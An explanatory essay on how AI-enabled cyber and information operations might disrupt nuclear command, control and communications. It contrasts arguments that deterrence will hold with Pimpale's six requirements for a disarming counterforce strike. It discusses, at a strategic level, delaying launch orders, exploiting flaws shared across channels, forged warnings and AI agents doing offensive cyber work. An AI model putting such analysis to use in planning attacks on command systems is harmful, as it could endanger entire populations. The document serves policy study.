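# AI, attacks on command and control, and the future of nuclear deterrence

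## How nuclear deterrence depends on command and control

Nuclear deterrence tries to prevent an attack by threatening retaliation whose harm to the attacker would outweigh any possible gain. The threat requires both weapons and a way to use them while under attack. Specialists call the second requirement nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. It consists of the people, procedures, sensors, command posts and links a state uses to detect an attack, decide what to do, and send orders to its nuclear forces. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, compare NC3 to a nervous system and add that many officials count it as another "leg" of the US deterrent, alongside land-based missiles, submarines and bombers.

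Missiles launched from another continent can land in less than half an hour. The state under attack has to detect them, confirm that they are real, reach the person who can order a nuclear strike, get a decision, and send it to crews at sea, underground and in the air. Some of its command posts and radio links may already be lost. If AI-enabled cyber and information operations could stop one of these steps, weapons might survive the attack but never receive an order. If a rival believed beforehand that this would happen, the threat of retaliation would deter it less, whether or not the belief was correct.

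### Retaliation and stability

Deterrence by retaliation requires a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still respond with a devastating nuclear strike. If one state can destroy its rival's forces by striking first, it has a motive to do so in a crisis. The rival knows this and has a motive to fire before it loses its weapons, which gives the first state even more reason to strike quickly. If both states can retaliate even after being attacked, neither gains by striking first.

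That condition is strategic stability in the narrow sense. The usual reference is a joint statement that the US and Soviet governments issued on 1 June 1990 (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). The two sides pledged to seek agreements that would make their forces more survivable, "remove incentives for a nuclear first strike" and settle the relationship between offensive and defensive weapons. This is a list of aims, but later writers have treated it as a definition. *Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability* (Karasev, 2020), a Russian account, treats the removal of first-strike incentives as the essence of the idea. The remedies in the 1990 statement concerned hardware, such as fewer warheads on each missile and priority for highly survivable systems. The statement does not mention the networks that carry orders, although it lists an "unexpected technological breakthrough" among the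 possible causes of nuclear war.

A second strike requires working command and control as well as survivable hardware. Much of the literature on nuclear strategy assumes that a secure second-strike capability is easy to obtain, but Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that weaknesses in command and control undermine this assumption.

The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* calculates the expected damage to a target as the product of four probabilities: that the weapon works, that it survives an enemy strike before launch, that it gets through the defences, and that it does the intended damage on arrival. If each is 0.9, the product is about 0.66. The calculation leaves out the chance that the launch order is never given or doesn't arrive. Including a probability of one half that the order is given and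 arrives would lower the result to 0.33, but this average is misleading because a lost order can idle every weapon waiting for it, whereas a faulty motor stops only one missile. The attacker would face something closer to an even chance of full retaliation or none, and much of the disagreement over AI and deterrence is about whether any leader would accept that risk.

### From warning to launch

The United States is the example here because it publishes more about its NC3 than other nuclear states do. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) estimates that US NC3 consists of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems spread across the armed services. Nobody designed them as a whole, and Cortino and Murphy describe a patchwork that grew over decades. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of sustaining and modernising US NC3 at $154 billion for 2025 to 2034.

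Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's rocket motor within minutes of liftoff, and radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain then track the missile in mid-flight.

Staff then assess the warning. They combine the sensor data with intelligence, check them in voice calls to the sensor sites, and estimate how likely it is that an attack is in progress. The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, makes this judgement for North America. Staff look for two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, typically infrared and radar, so that one faulty instrument cannot raise the alarm alone. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, connects official guidance on this point with two false warnings of Soviet attack, one caused by a training tape in 1979 and the other by a failed computer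 chip in 1980.

The assessment then goes to the President, the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in an emergency conference. Only the President can order nuclear use. A military aide carries the war plans and communications equipment. The President chooses among prepared options and proves his identity with codes from a card. Hays puts the warning time at as little as 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for some missiles fired from submarines. Detection and assessment use up part of that time before the conference begins.

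How much time pressure matters depends on when the state plans to retaliate. Under launch on warning, it retaliates on sensor evidence of an attack, before warheads land. It can also wait for the first detonations, or ride out the whole attack and retaliate afterwards. US plans contain elements of all three, and Washington is deliberately vague about which it would follow. Karasev describes launch on warning as Russia's adopted posture. The choice affects where command and control is most vulnerable. A state that launches on warning relies heavily on its sensors, because a sensor error could start a war, while one that plans to ride out the attack needs command posts and communications links that still work after nuclear explosions.

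Once the President has decided, the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command, which runs the US nuclear forces, turn the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code that receiving crews can authenticate. They send it by several routes at once, including satellites, ordinary radio bands and aircraft that trail long wire antennas. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington distinguishes a "thick line" of everyday and crisis communications from a "thin line" that must keep the President connected through the worst conditions. Most of the 250 NC3 systems could probably suffer a fault without breaking the thin line, so a breach of one component would not necessarily cut the President off.

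Orders reach the different forces in different ways:

- Missile submarines stay submerged, since surfacing would give away their position, and listen for very low frequency radio signals that penetrate seawater. Communication is their weak side, but they are hard to find and can usually afford to wait.
- Silo missiles sit at fixed, known sites with permanent links to their launch crews. They can respond fastest, nobody can recall them after launch, and they may not outlast a long delay. If the ground control centres fail, a crew aboard an E-6B aircraft can launch them.
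- Mobile launchers, which Russia has and the United States does not, survive by leaving their bases. In doing so they leave the fixed cables behind, so the order has to come by radio or satellite.

Bombers can take off early and turn back, which gives a leader more time. Command and control must also continue after the first launch. The Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* lists functions from detecting the attack, through the leaders' conference and the authenticated order, to enduring control of surviving forces. Without enduring control, a government could start a retaliation and be unable to stop it.

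### Always and never

Every nuclear state wants its weapons to work whenever the legitimate authority orders their use, and never otherwise. These goals conflict. Lindsay (2019) explains in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that weapons ready at a moment's notice are more likely to go off by mistake, while weapons behind many safeguards are easier for an enemy to destroy or disable before anyone can use them.

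The "never" demand favours central control. One leader or a small group holds the authority, and few staffs can turn a decision into a valid order. Electronic locks on the weapons, called permissive action links, require a code from higher command. Each safeguard makes unauthorised use harder but also reduces the number of places an attacker needs to hit. Hays points out that many critical US nodes cluster around Washington and Colorado Springs. Strategists call an attack on such a centre decapitation, and fear of it led the United States to put command posts in aircraft. The Department of Defense keeps one of its E-4B command aircraft ready to take off within minutes, though Cortino and Murphy write that at least one is in the air at all times.

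The other option is pre-delegation, in which a government gives lower commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. An attack on the capital then no longer prevents retaliation, but more people can start a nuclear war. Arceneaux argues that when a state delegates matters more than whether it does, because every state must at some point hand usable weapons to the people who will fire them. He finds that Russia and North Korea would do so early in a crisis and China only late. In his view, China's arrangement is the safest for everybody during a crisis but also the most vulnerable to a first strike, which, if well aimed, might leave nobody in China able to respond. If a government with such an arrangement began to doubt its communications with its forces, it would have a clear reason to delegate sooner.

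Some arrangements fall in between. If US ground command centres stop working, a senior officer aboard an airborne command post can direct nuclear operations under classified procedures. British prime ministers write "letters of last resort" to the captains of missile submarines, with instructions in case all communications are lost. Because the letters are already on board, a network intrusion on the day of the attack could not stop the orders in them. Hays finds no public evidence of an American equivalent to these letters.

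### Three kinds of disruption

The "information sphere" covers networks, the data in them, and the people who act on that data, treated as one field of conflict. Disrupting NC3 in this sphere means blocking, delaying or corrupting the system's work without necessarily destroying its equipment. Disruption can take three forms, and their consequences differ too much to treat "a cyberattack on NC3" as one thing.

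An attacker can cut a link so that a warning does not reach the command centre or an order does not reach the crew. The standard defence is redundancy. If an order travels by four routes and an attacker has an even chance of cutting each, all four fail about 6 percent of the time, provided the routes fail independently. Four routes that share a piece of faulty software could all fail together, and the figure might then be as high as 50 percent. Lindsay therefore recommends varied equipment as well as spare copies, though he warns that varied systems are harder to make work together.

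An attacker might have the more modest aim of delaying a launch. A ten-minute delay could determine whether a missile leaves its silo before the incoming warhead lands, but it would hardly matter to a submarine on patrol. Delay therefore does the most harm to states that depend on launch on warning or keep most of their weapons at fixed sites.

Corrupted data can hide a real attack or show one that is not happening, and the people reading the screens may have no sign that anything is wrong. Cutting off or delaying information mainly threatens the "always" half of the requirement, whereas corrupting it threatens both halves. The practice of checking missile warnings against two sources gives some protection, because a forger would have to make the infrared and radar data agree. But a president in a crisis also reads intelligence summaries and foreign leaders' statements, which may be easier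 to forge.

Older methods can produce some of the same effects. Missiles can destroy a command post or a satellite, and a nuclear burst at high altitude can damage electronics over a wide area. Jamming overwhelms a radio link with outside noise and generally lasts only as long as the jammer transmits. US planners have faced these threats for decades. The Nautilus Institute's *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3* describes the feared result of a Soviet strike on American communications as a "ragged" response, weaker than an undamaged force could have delivered. The Department of Defense already expects nuclear effects to interrupt some of its links for minutes to hours. A network intruder would therefore face a system whose builders planned for broken links, but perhaps less thoroughly for working links that carry false information.

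Intrusions are also less visible than bombs. A destroyed radar is easy to see and it is usually obvious who attacked it, while an intruder may sit undetected in a network for years. Defenders can often repair the damage once they find it, as Lindsay notes, so the intruder has a strong reason to stay hidden. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) advises US planners to assume that they will not immediately know who is behind a non-kinetic attack (one without physical force).

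### Where AI comes in

AI could help attackers with each kind of disruption. Tools that find software flaws could reveal more ways to cut a link, including flaws shared by supposedly independent routes. Lindsay observes that almost every cyber operation needs custom engineering and long intelligence work for its target. If AI took over part of that labour, an attacker could work on many systems at once, and even small faults across dozens of them might slow an order. Forgery is the obvious way AI could contribute to corruption. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, expects adversaries to fabricate recordings of political and military leaders and to manipulate the indicators on which strategic warning depends. Defenders can use the same tools to find and repair flaws first, and Hays suggests that AI could detect an interruption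 and reroute traffic faster than human operators. Better analysis of sensor data might also expose a false alarm in time, which Karasev counts as a gain for stability under launch on warning.

All of this concerns AI as a means of attacking or protecting an NC3 system, but much of the public debate is about whether a state should place AI inside its own NC3 to interpret warnings, suggest options or, at the extreme, launch weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi addressed that second problem in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement does not limit what either state may do to the other's networks. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3, but he thought its use in neighbouring intelligence and conventional systems was almost certain. The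 two problems overlap in such systems, because an AI system that helps to interpret warnings gives an opponent another target to deceive, for instance by tampering with its training data.

Analysts draw four conclusions. Some hold that deterrence will change little in the near term, because no attacker could be sure enough of stopping every order to retaliate. Others think that AI could eventually stop a rival from retaliating, or weaken the retaliation so much that a first strike becomes thinkable. A third group worries most about unintended escalation, especially through the "entanglement" that Acton (2018) describes, in which nuclear and conventional missions share the same sensors, links or command posts. A fourth group, many of them in Russia and China, argues that the information sphere needs its own rules of stability, under a broader notion of strategic stability than that of 1990.

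## The view that nuclear deterrence will change little in the near term

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, have made the fullest case that nuclear deterrence will survive AI. They published it in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025). They defended it at length in a March 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence (probably)*.

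Winter-Levy and Lalwani were answering writers such as Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who think that very advanced AI could let one state dominate its rivals completely. They reply that nuclear weapons are already an obstacle to such domination. The US economy is almost 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet Washington struggles to get either government to do what it wants. Even if AI made the United States richer still, it would face the same limit as long as those governments could retaliate. The question is therefore whether AI can take away a rival's second-strike capability. An attacker could try to find and destroy every weapon, disable the rival's NC3, or shoot down whatever the rival fires back. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will make any of these methods reliable enough to act on.

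### What the claim covers

They argue that deterrence will hold as long as the threatened states adapt as fast as AI progress turns into military advantage, but they don't put a date on the claim. They set aside a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, and say that it could change their conclusion.

Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for the next 20 years and beyond. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, look 10 to 20 years ahead and are less definite. They think the same technologies could either weaken command and control or make it more resilient.

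The claim is hard to refute because it has no date attached. If a state found a way to disarm its rival in 2032, a defender of the view could say that progress had been fast. The view is probably best read as a conditional forecast that deterrence will survive if AI improves gradually enough for governments to notice and respond.

### Everything at once

An attacker who wants to escape retaliation has to succeed against silos, mobile launchers, submarines and command posts at nearly the same moment. Winter-Levy notes that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one could deny the attacker any meaningful victory. An attack on NC3 also has to disable as much as possible before the victim notices, because a half-finished attack looks like the opening of a nuclear war and gives the victim a reason to fire.

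Winter-Levy does see a more modest use for cyber operations. An intrusion that slowed the victim's response would give the attacker more time to hunt for launchers and submarines. This makes the attacker's task easier, because it no longer has to block every launch order permanently. But its other attacks would still have to succeed, and any submarine it hadn't found could still retaliate after the delay.

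Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought on how certain an attacker needs to be of success. Most academic specialists hold that if even 10 percent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal got through, the United States would be devastated, so destroying the other 90 percent would achieve little. The other school favours damage limitation, which means reducing the harm from retaliation even if the attacker can't prevent it entirely. Its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20, and US policy has long followed this approach. Winter-Levy says that what counts as unacceptable damage is a political question that technology can't settle. The view that deterrence will change little therefore depends on the assumption that leaders would demand near-certain success before attacking.

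Winter-Levy and Lalwani offer some support for that assumption. Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, and asks whether the president would believe it, let alone launch hundreds of warheads because of it. Winter-Levy points out that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the years when only the United States had nuclear weapons. This is some evidence for the assumption, since Moscow could not threaten nuclear retaliation at the time, but it concerns one government in unusual circumstances.

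### Redundancy and the shared flaw

An attacker also faces many separate systems. Lalwani counts more than 150 in US NC3, while the Congressional Research Service reports 250, perhaps because the two define a system differently. Some command bunkers in China, Russia and the United States lie at least 700 metres down in solid rock. Airborne command posts can stay beyond the horizon of surveillance radars. The communications use different frequencies and software, and Winter-Levy suggests that some may not be digital, in which case they could not be hacked.

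That last protection is weakening. Hays writes that US NC3 is moving from analogue to digital equipment, which makes it faster and more resilient but also creates new vulnerabilities. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that the cyber risk could grow as states modernise. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Department of Defense wants to draw on commercial systems for future improvements.

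They argue that having hundreds or thousands of satellites helps protect every major nuclear power, but this point is weaker than it sounds because most satellites have nothing to do with nuclear command. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a small number of satellites in high, geosynchronous orbit handle strategic communications and early warning. They expect that large constellations in low orbit could replace these. Commercial prices make that plausible, since a Starlink satellite costs about $250,000, compared with about $50 million for an Iridium satellite in the late 1990s.

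Redundant channels make a launch order harder to block. The real figures are secret, but suppose for illustration that an order can travel by five channels and that an attacker has a 90 percent chance of cutting each one. If the channels fail independently, the chance of cutting all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, which leaves a 41 percent chance that the order gets through. To be 99 percent sure of stopping it, the attacker would need a 99.8 percent chance of cutting each channel, or about one failure in 500 attempts.

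Now suppose the five channels may share a flaw, and the attacker has a 0.5 chance of disabling all of them through it. If that fails, the attacker has to cut them one at a time as before. The total chance of success is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.59), or about 0.80. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of channels.

| Channels | Chance of cutting all, if independent | Chance with a 0.5 chance of a shared flaw |
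|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.56 |

Adding channels soon brings the attacker's chance of success close to zero if the channels have no flaw in common, but never below 0.5 if they do. The redundancy argument therefore depends on the channels failing independently, and a count of 150 or 250 systems is very little evidence that they would. A constellation of a thousand identical satellites would be hard to shoot down, but a single software error might disable them all at once.

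Even so, 0.80 is well short of 0.99. To reach 0.99 against five channels, the attacker would have to be about 98 percent sure that the shared flaw existed and would work when used. A shared flaw would therefore make an attack much more likely to succeed, but still too risky for a leader who insists on near-certainty.

Some dependence between channels is public knowledge. The E-6B aircraft that can launch silo missiles also relay orders to missile submarines, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so one fleet backs up two parts of the US deterrent. The Navy's planned replacement will serve only the submarines, and the Air Force is looking for a separate aircraft for the silo missiles.

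Encryption is another possible shared weakness. Much of it depends on certain mathematical problems being extremely hard to solve, and Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) reports growing concern that AI could find a way around them. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote in November 2026 that he was "virtually certain" that AI companies were holding back major results in cryptography. Breaking a cipher might let an attacker forge orders. Radios would still work, but crews who could no longer tell real orders from forged ones might be effectively cut off. How far this applies to launch orders depends on which ciphers protect them and whether several channels use the same one.

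### Staying hidden, and attacking without a rehearsal

An attacker who wants to disable a network at a chosen moment usually has to get in beforehand and stay in. The longer the intruder stays, the more chances the defender has to discover them, and a government that found an intruder in its nuclear networks might interpret the intrusion as preparation for a first strike. The defender may also accidentally close the way in with an ordinary software update.

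Winter-Levy accepts that NC3 networks almost certainly contain exploitable flaws, so his argument is mainly about whether an attacker could keep access and use it with confidence. He expects states to defend these networks better than almost any others, using AI tools of their own, and he leaves open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Researchers can measure how well current AI systems break into networks. The argument about access would weaken if AI shortened the time between getting in and doing damage, because an attacker who needs hours inside a network runs less risk than one who needs months.

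The testing problem is harder for an attacker to get around. A state can fire a new missile on a test range, but it can't try out an attack on a rival's real NC3, because the trial could look like the start of a nuclear war. It has to practise on a virtual or physical model, whose accuracy depends on how much the state knows about a network that the rival keeps secret. In the calculation above, the attacker needed a failure rate of about one in 500 on each channel. It is hard to see how anyone could establish that rate without testing on the real system.

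Defenders have an advantage over attackers because they know their own systems. In a book review, *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Stanford researcher Herbert Lin (2025) explains that a state with hidden missile forces can simulate attacks on its own systems and see which countermeasures work, while the attacker has to plan without knowing what those countermeasures are. The same reasoning applies to networks.

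But a defender's knowledge has limits too. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 instruction that the Nautilus Institute obtained from US Strategic Command under freedom of information law. Under the instruction, the armed services must estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid launch order and complete every step in time. The services simulate launches of silo missiles twice a year, and an exercise called Giant Ball checks the radio link between the airborne launch control aircraft and the missile fields. A connection rate of 99 percent over a year counts as fully satisfactory, and anything below 96 percent as unacceptable.

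The results of these tests are classified. The official damage calculation leaves out the delivery of orders, so according to Hayes, the overall probability that an order leads to a strike is unknown. He worries that the method gives commanders too much confidence in how the system would perform in war. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force once in 27 months. He also said he couldn't really explain why the system worked so well.

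Hyten's remark both supports and weakens the case for continuity. If the commander of the system can't explain why it works, a foreign intruder probably has a poor model of it, which makes an attack even harder to test. But a government that doesn't fully understand its own system can't be confident that its channels don't share a flaw.

### Retaliation without orders from the capital

Even if the attacker cuts every channel, retaliation may still follow, because some states have prepared for the loss of their leaders. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani gives the example of the British letters of last resort. She says submarine commanders have procedures for judging whether a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. If they conclude that it has, they open the prime minister's letter, which may instruct them to launch.

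Winter-Levy also cites Perimeter, or Dead Hand, a Soviet Cold War system that he says would automatically trigger retaliation if it detected the destruction of the national leadership. He thinks states may well still have such measures.

These arrangements considerably reduce an attacker's chance of preventing retaliation. If a fallback has an even chance of working, again only for illustration, the attacker with a 0.80 chance of cutting all five channels has a 0.40 chance of preventing retaliation. The fallback doesn't need to be reliable to have this effect, and the attacker doesn't know how reliable it is. No one outside the British government knows what the current letters contain.

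Fallbacks have their own dangers because they depend on a person or machine correctly interpreting a loss of contact. A British submarine captain cut off by a network attack has to decide whether Britain has been destroyed, and an automatic system could respond to false data.

The argument also applies to some states better than others. Arceneaux's finding that China delegates only late in a crisis suggests that China has much less to fall back on. This is a problem for the case as a whole, because Winter-Levy and Lalwani focus largely on rivalry between the United States and China.

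### Cheap countermeasures and slow replacements

States that feel threatened will respond, and many of their options are cheap. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention nets over roads, decoy launchers, vehicles that drive faster or transmit less, and recordings of submarine noise played underwater. None of these requires AI as good as the attacker's. Lin points to a long record of such responses. When missile defences appeared, states put several warheads on each missile, and when radar exposed their bombers, they jammed it and flew lower.

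Nearly all these examples concern weapons, but NC3 is harder to adapt cheaply. Engineers can repair a software flaw quickly once they know about it, but much of the equipment takes years to replace. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Navy plans to keep the E-6B flying until fiscal year 2038, and that government auditors see possible cost and schedule problems in parts of the wider programme. Congress has at least required the Department of Defense to assess these networks' resilience to cyberattack every year, and a 2021 law ordered an independent review of the safety and reliability of nuclear weapons and NC3.

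States sometimes adapt too slowly. Winter-Levy cites research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, who found that from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than people generally recognise. The Soviet boats were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, and Moscow was slow to change how it built and used them. Winter-Levy adds that the US advantage never came close to making a disarming strike possible.

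AI could make such a lag longer because rivals can't see some advances. They would notice thousands of new sensors in the ocean or a large missile defence system under construction, but they might not notice that a state had become much better at analysing intelligence it already collects. Winter-Levy concedes this. The same is presumably true of a newly discovered way into a network.

### Deception and hard computation

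Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, doubts for a separate reason that AI will make a disarming strike reliable. He argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence under uncertainty* that more sensors and better computers will not give commanders a complete picture of the battlefield.

One problem is that the data may be false. Lin, whose review sets out the argument, explains that an analyst needs a theory of which reports to trust and can't get it from the same doubtful data. AI makes the problem worse for the side doing the searching by helping the other side deceive it. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review of the book, Karadeniz (2025) describes Geist's "fog-of-war machines", which combine AI-generated deepfakes, false signals and radar deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts this idea with the fear that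 superintelligent AI could make a disarming strike possible.

Geist also makes an argument from computer science. Many different arrangements of hidden launchers could fit the same sensor readings. New data rule out some arrangements but also add constraints that the computer has to satisfy, and the computing required can grow faster than the computing power available. The calculation could then take far too long to be useful for planning an attack.

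Lin likes the book but sees two limits to its mathematical argument. The results describe the worst possible cases, and the problems on real battlefields may be easier to solve. A computer can also often find an approximate answer far more quickly than the best one.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each used AI to disprove the exponential time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about 3-SAT, a standard logic problem that asks whether a set of switches can be set to satisfy a list of rules. Most theorists had assumed that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of switches. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that the faster methods have little practical use so far because they require so much computing. The larger P versus NP question, whether every problem with an easily checked solution also has an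 efficient method for finding one, is still open. The new results don't give military planners a usable tool, but they make it riskier to base a security argument on the belief that a type of problem will stay hard.

Approximate answers may help an attacker less than Lin's point suggests. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives the example of a route through 24,978 places in Sweden. A researcher found the route in March 2003, but proving that no shorter one existed took another fourteen months. A delivery company could have used the route at once, but someone planning a disarming strike needs some assurance that there are no more launchers to find, because a search that finds 98 out of 100 leaves two that can fire.

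All of this is about finding weapons, and it protects NC3 less because an intruder may need only one flaw in the right place, not a complete picture of a country. Deception is more useful for protecting NC3, since a defender can plant false information for an intruder to steal. But an attacker can use the same methods against a state's warning systems. Geist himself thinks AI could have a huge effect on deterrence even if retaliatory forces remain safe.

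### What outsiders can check

The best-supported arguments for this view rest on physics. Seawater blocks radar, modern submarines are very quiet, and AI will change neither fact. But physical barriers mostly protect weapons and command posts against sensors and bombs. Seven hundred metres of rock protects the people in a bunker, but their orders still have to leave through a cable or an antenna. Some barriers have also weakened. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that decades of technological change, especially in weapon accuracy, have made NC3 easier to find and attack.

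Other parts depend on how well organisations perform. The defender has to keep its channels different from one another, repair flaws and notice new threats. The attacker has to build AI into a large military bureaucracy and coordinate thousands of steps that nobody has carried out before. Winter-Levy expects institutions to change more slowly than technology, which restrains attackers but could equally delay defenders.

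The facts that matter most for cyber operations are largely secret, including how much of each country's NC3 is still analogue, which channels share software, how the tests turned out, and what fallbacks exist. Secrecy also hinders attackers, which is part of the case that deterrence will change little. Yet an intruder who had spent years inside a network would know far more than any outside analyst, and might know of a flaw that the defender had missed. The case is therefore strong for submarines but much weaker for NC3, where Winter-Levy himself calls cyber operations the biggest area of uncertainty.

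### Arms racing and accidents

Winter-Levy and Lalwani don't think their conclusion makes the future safe, because the measures that preserve a second strike can also be dangerous. A state that fears for its forces may build more warheads and put more of them on mobile launchers, which have more accidents when they drive faster. If a government pre-delegates launch authority so that it can send fewer signals, or cuts the steps needed for a counterattack, it becomes easier to start a war by mistake. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are particularly concerned about states with fewer resources and less experience managing nuclear weapons, such as India and Pakistan.

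A government might take these steps even if the threat were imaginary, because it would be acting on its beliefs about what a rival's AI could do. They therefore want US officials to be careful about describing AI as a race for a decisive weapon. They also recommend open lines of communication between nuclear rivals and reviews of nuclear systems for flaws that advanced AI could exploit.

Horowitz (2026) suggests that the more confidence a nuclear state has in its second strike, the less likely it seems to be to use AI in ways that could make a crisis escalate at machine speed. He offers this tentatively because the technology is still young. If he is right, a government that lost faith in its command and control could turn to riskier automation even while it could still retaliate.

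## The view that AI could stop a rival from retaliating

The opposing case starts with cyber operations, which Winter-Levy finds the hardest part of the problem to judge. Officials and journalists have long described cyber weapons as strategic, but publicly known operations have rarely had broad or lasting effects. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, attributes this to three constraints. Attackers could not confidently predict an operation's effects, had to work through complex classification rules on who may know about secret material, and never had enough experts to carry out sophisticated attacks at scale.

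Sulmeyer expects AI agents, systems that can pursue a goal with some autonomy, to do the most to relieve the shortage of experts. A human specialist takes years to train and can work on only a few targets at a time, whereas an attacker could run many copies of an agent at once. Just Security describes a possible future agent that might do the work of an entire organisation in a single deployment. Such agents might also keep changing their behaviour, which would make them harder to detect and could let an intruder stay in a network for longer. That would partly weaken one of Winter-Levy's main objections.

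Some evidence already suggests that expertise is becoming less scarce. RAND researchers had earlier tested whether AI helped people with offensive cyber tasks and found no statistically significant benefit. But Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the AI agents of April 2026 made such capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special training. This supports Sulmeyer on the third constraint, though a novice who can complete a cyber exercise is still far from being able to threaten a nuclear command network.

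The other two constraints matter more in the nuclear case than in most others. Extra labour can help an attacker build a better model of a rival's NC3, but the model's accuracy is still limited by the available intelligence, and nobody can rehearse on the real system. An attack would also have to fit the timetable of submarine and missile crews, and classification rules would presumably keep most of them from knowing about it. AI can't waive those rules, although a government could.

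### Buying time

The case becomes stronger if disruption only has to buy time, as Winter-Levy suggests it might, while other weapons find and strike the rival's forces. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, examines this idea in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* The paper treats launch on warning as a series of steps that must happen in order, from gathering evidence of an attack to getting the missiles a safe distance from their silos. A long enough delay at any step could leave the missiles in the ground when the attacker's warheads arrive.

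Suppose an attacker's missiles take 30 minutes to arrive and the defender needs 20 minutes to detect them, decide and launch. A ten-minute delay would use up the defender's margin. Even if engineers restored the defender's systems a minute later, the silos would already have been destroyed.

Pimpale thinks that the links to submarines are easier to interrupt than the links to silos, which can run through many buried cables. But submarines are also the forces best able to wait for delayed orders, whereas silo missiles can't wait. Delay is therefore of little use unless the attacker can also hunt submarines quickly.

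Backup arrangements also take time. Pimpale's account of Russia's Perimeter system differs from Winter-Levy's. He says it passed launch authority to officers in a bunker if they could not reach the leadership, rather than launching missiles automatically. He guesses that such a handover might add about ten minutes to a response, but stresses that this figure is very rough because no state publishes its procedure.

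In a shorter article, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale says an attacker is unlikely to be able to hack launch-on-warning systems outright. But he points to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that showed how AI can discover software flaws, and suggests that an attacker could use such flaws to confuse the systems, delay them or make leaders trust them less. A loss of trust might be enough, because US staff look for agreement between two kinds of sensor before they treat a warning as real, and an attacker who cast doubt on one would give them a good reason to wait.

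Cyber operations are nonetheless a fairly small part of Pimpale's scheme. He thinks preventing launch on warning is the part that depends least on AI, because missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in about ten minutes, and the technology already exists. Lieber and Press, two political scientists whose work he draws on, expected Russian leaders to need at least 15 minutes to absorb a warning and respond. A cyberattack would add to the delay, but the attacker could largely achieve the same effect without one. Pimpale also calls cyberattacks the hardest tool to guarantee, since a rival who detected the preparations might go on alert.

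States already combine cyber operations with force. *Emerging technologies and the future of strategic stability* notes that the US government has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities and against Venezuela in January 2026. American interest in stopping missiles before they launch, known as "left of launch", is older. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the term to a 2014 memo between the chiefs of the Army and Navy, who wanted such methods for missile defence. The Iran and Venezuela operations show that the US military can coordinate cyber and physical attacks. But neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the operations provide little evidence about whether a president would try this against Russia or China.

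### Pimpale's six requirements

A counterforce strike is an attack on an opponent's nuclear forces and their control, not on its cities. Pimpale lists six things that an attacker would have to do at the same time for such a strike to disarm a rival:

1. Suppress launch on warning, either by disabling it or by using weapons that arrive too quickly.
2. Locate all the missile submarines and destroy them within minutes.
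3. Locate and destroy the mobile launchers.
4. Destroy the silos, whose positions are known but which need almost a direct hit.
5. Shoot down the missiles that survive and are launched in reply.
6. Overcome the nuclear taboo, the deep reluctance of leaders to use nuclear weapons at all.

Pimpale thinks all of these are physically possible, and that the cost of doing them all at the necessary scale has protected deterrence. This is his main disagreement with people who rely on the physics of the ocean to keep submarines hidden. He thinks radar satellites, laser satellites and underwater drones could together expose submarines, though he admits that no single sensor would be decisive and that several have hard physical limits. He says Stefanick's more reassuring conclusion about submarines may well be right, but he thinks AI could give one side a lead of many years in the relevant technology.

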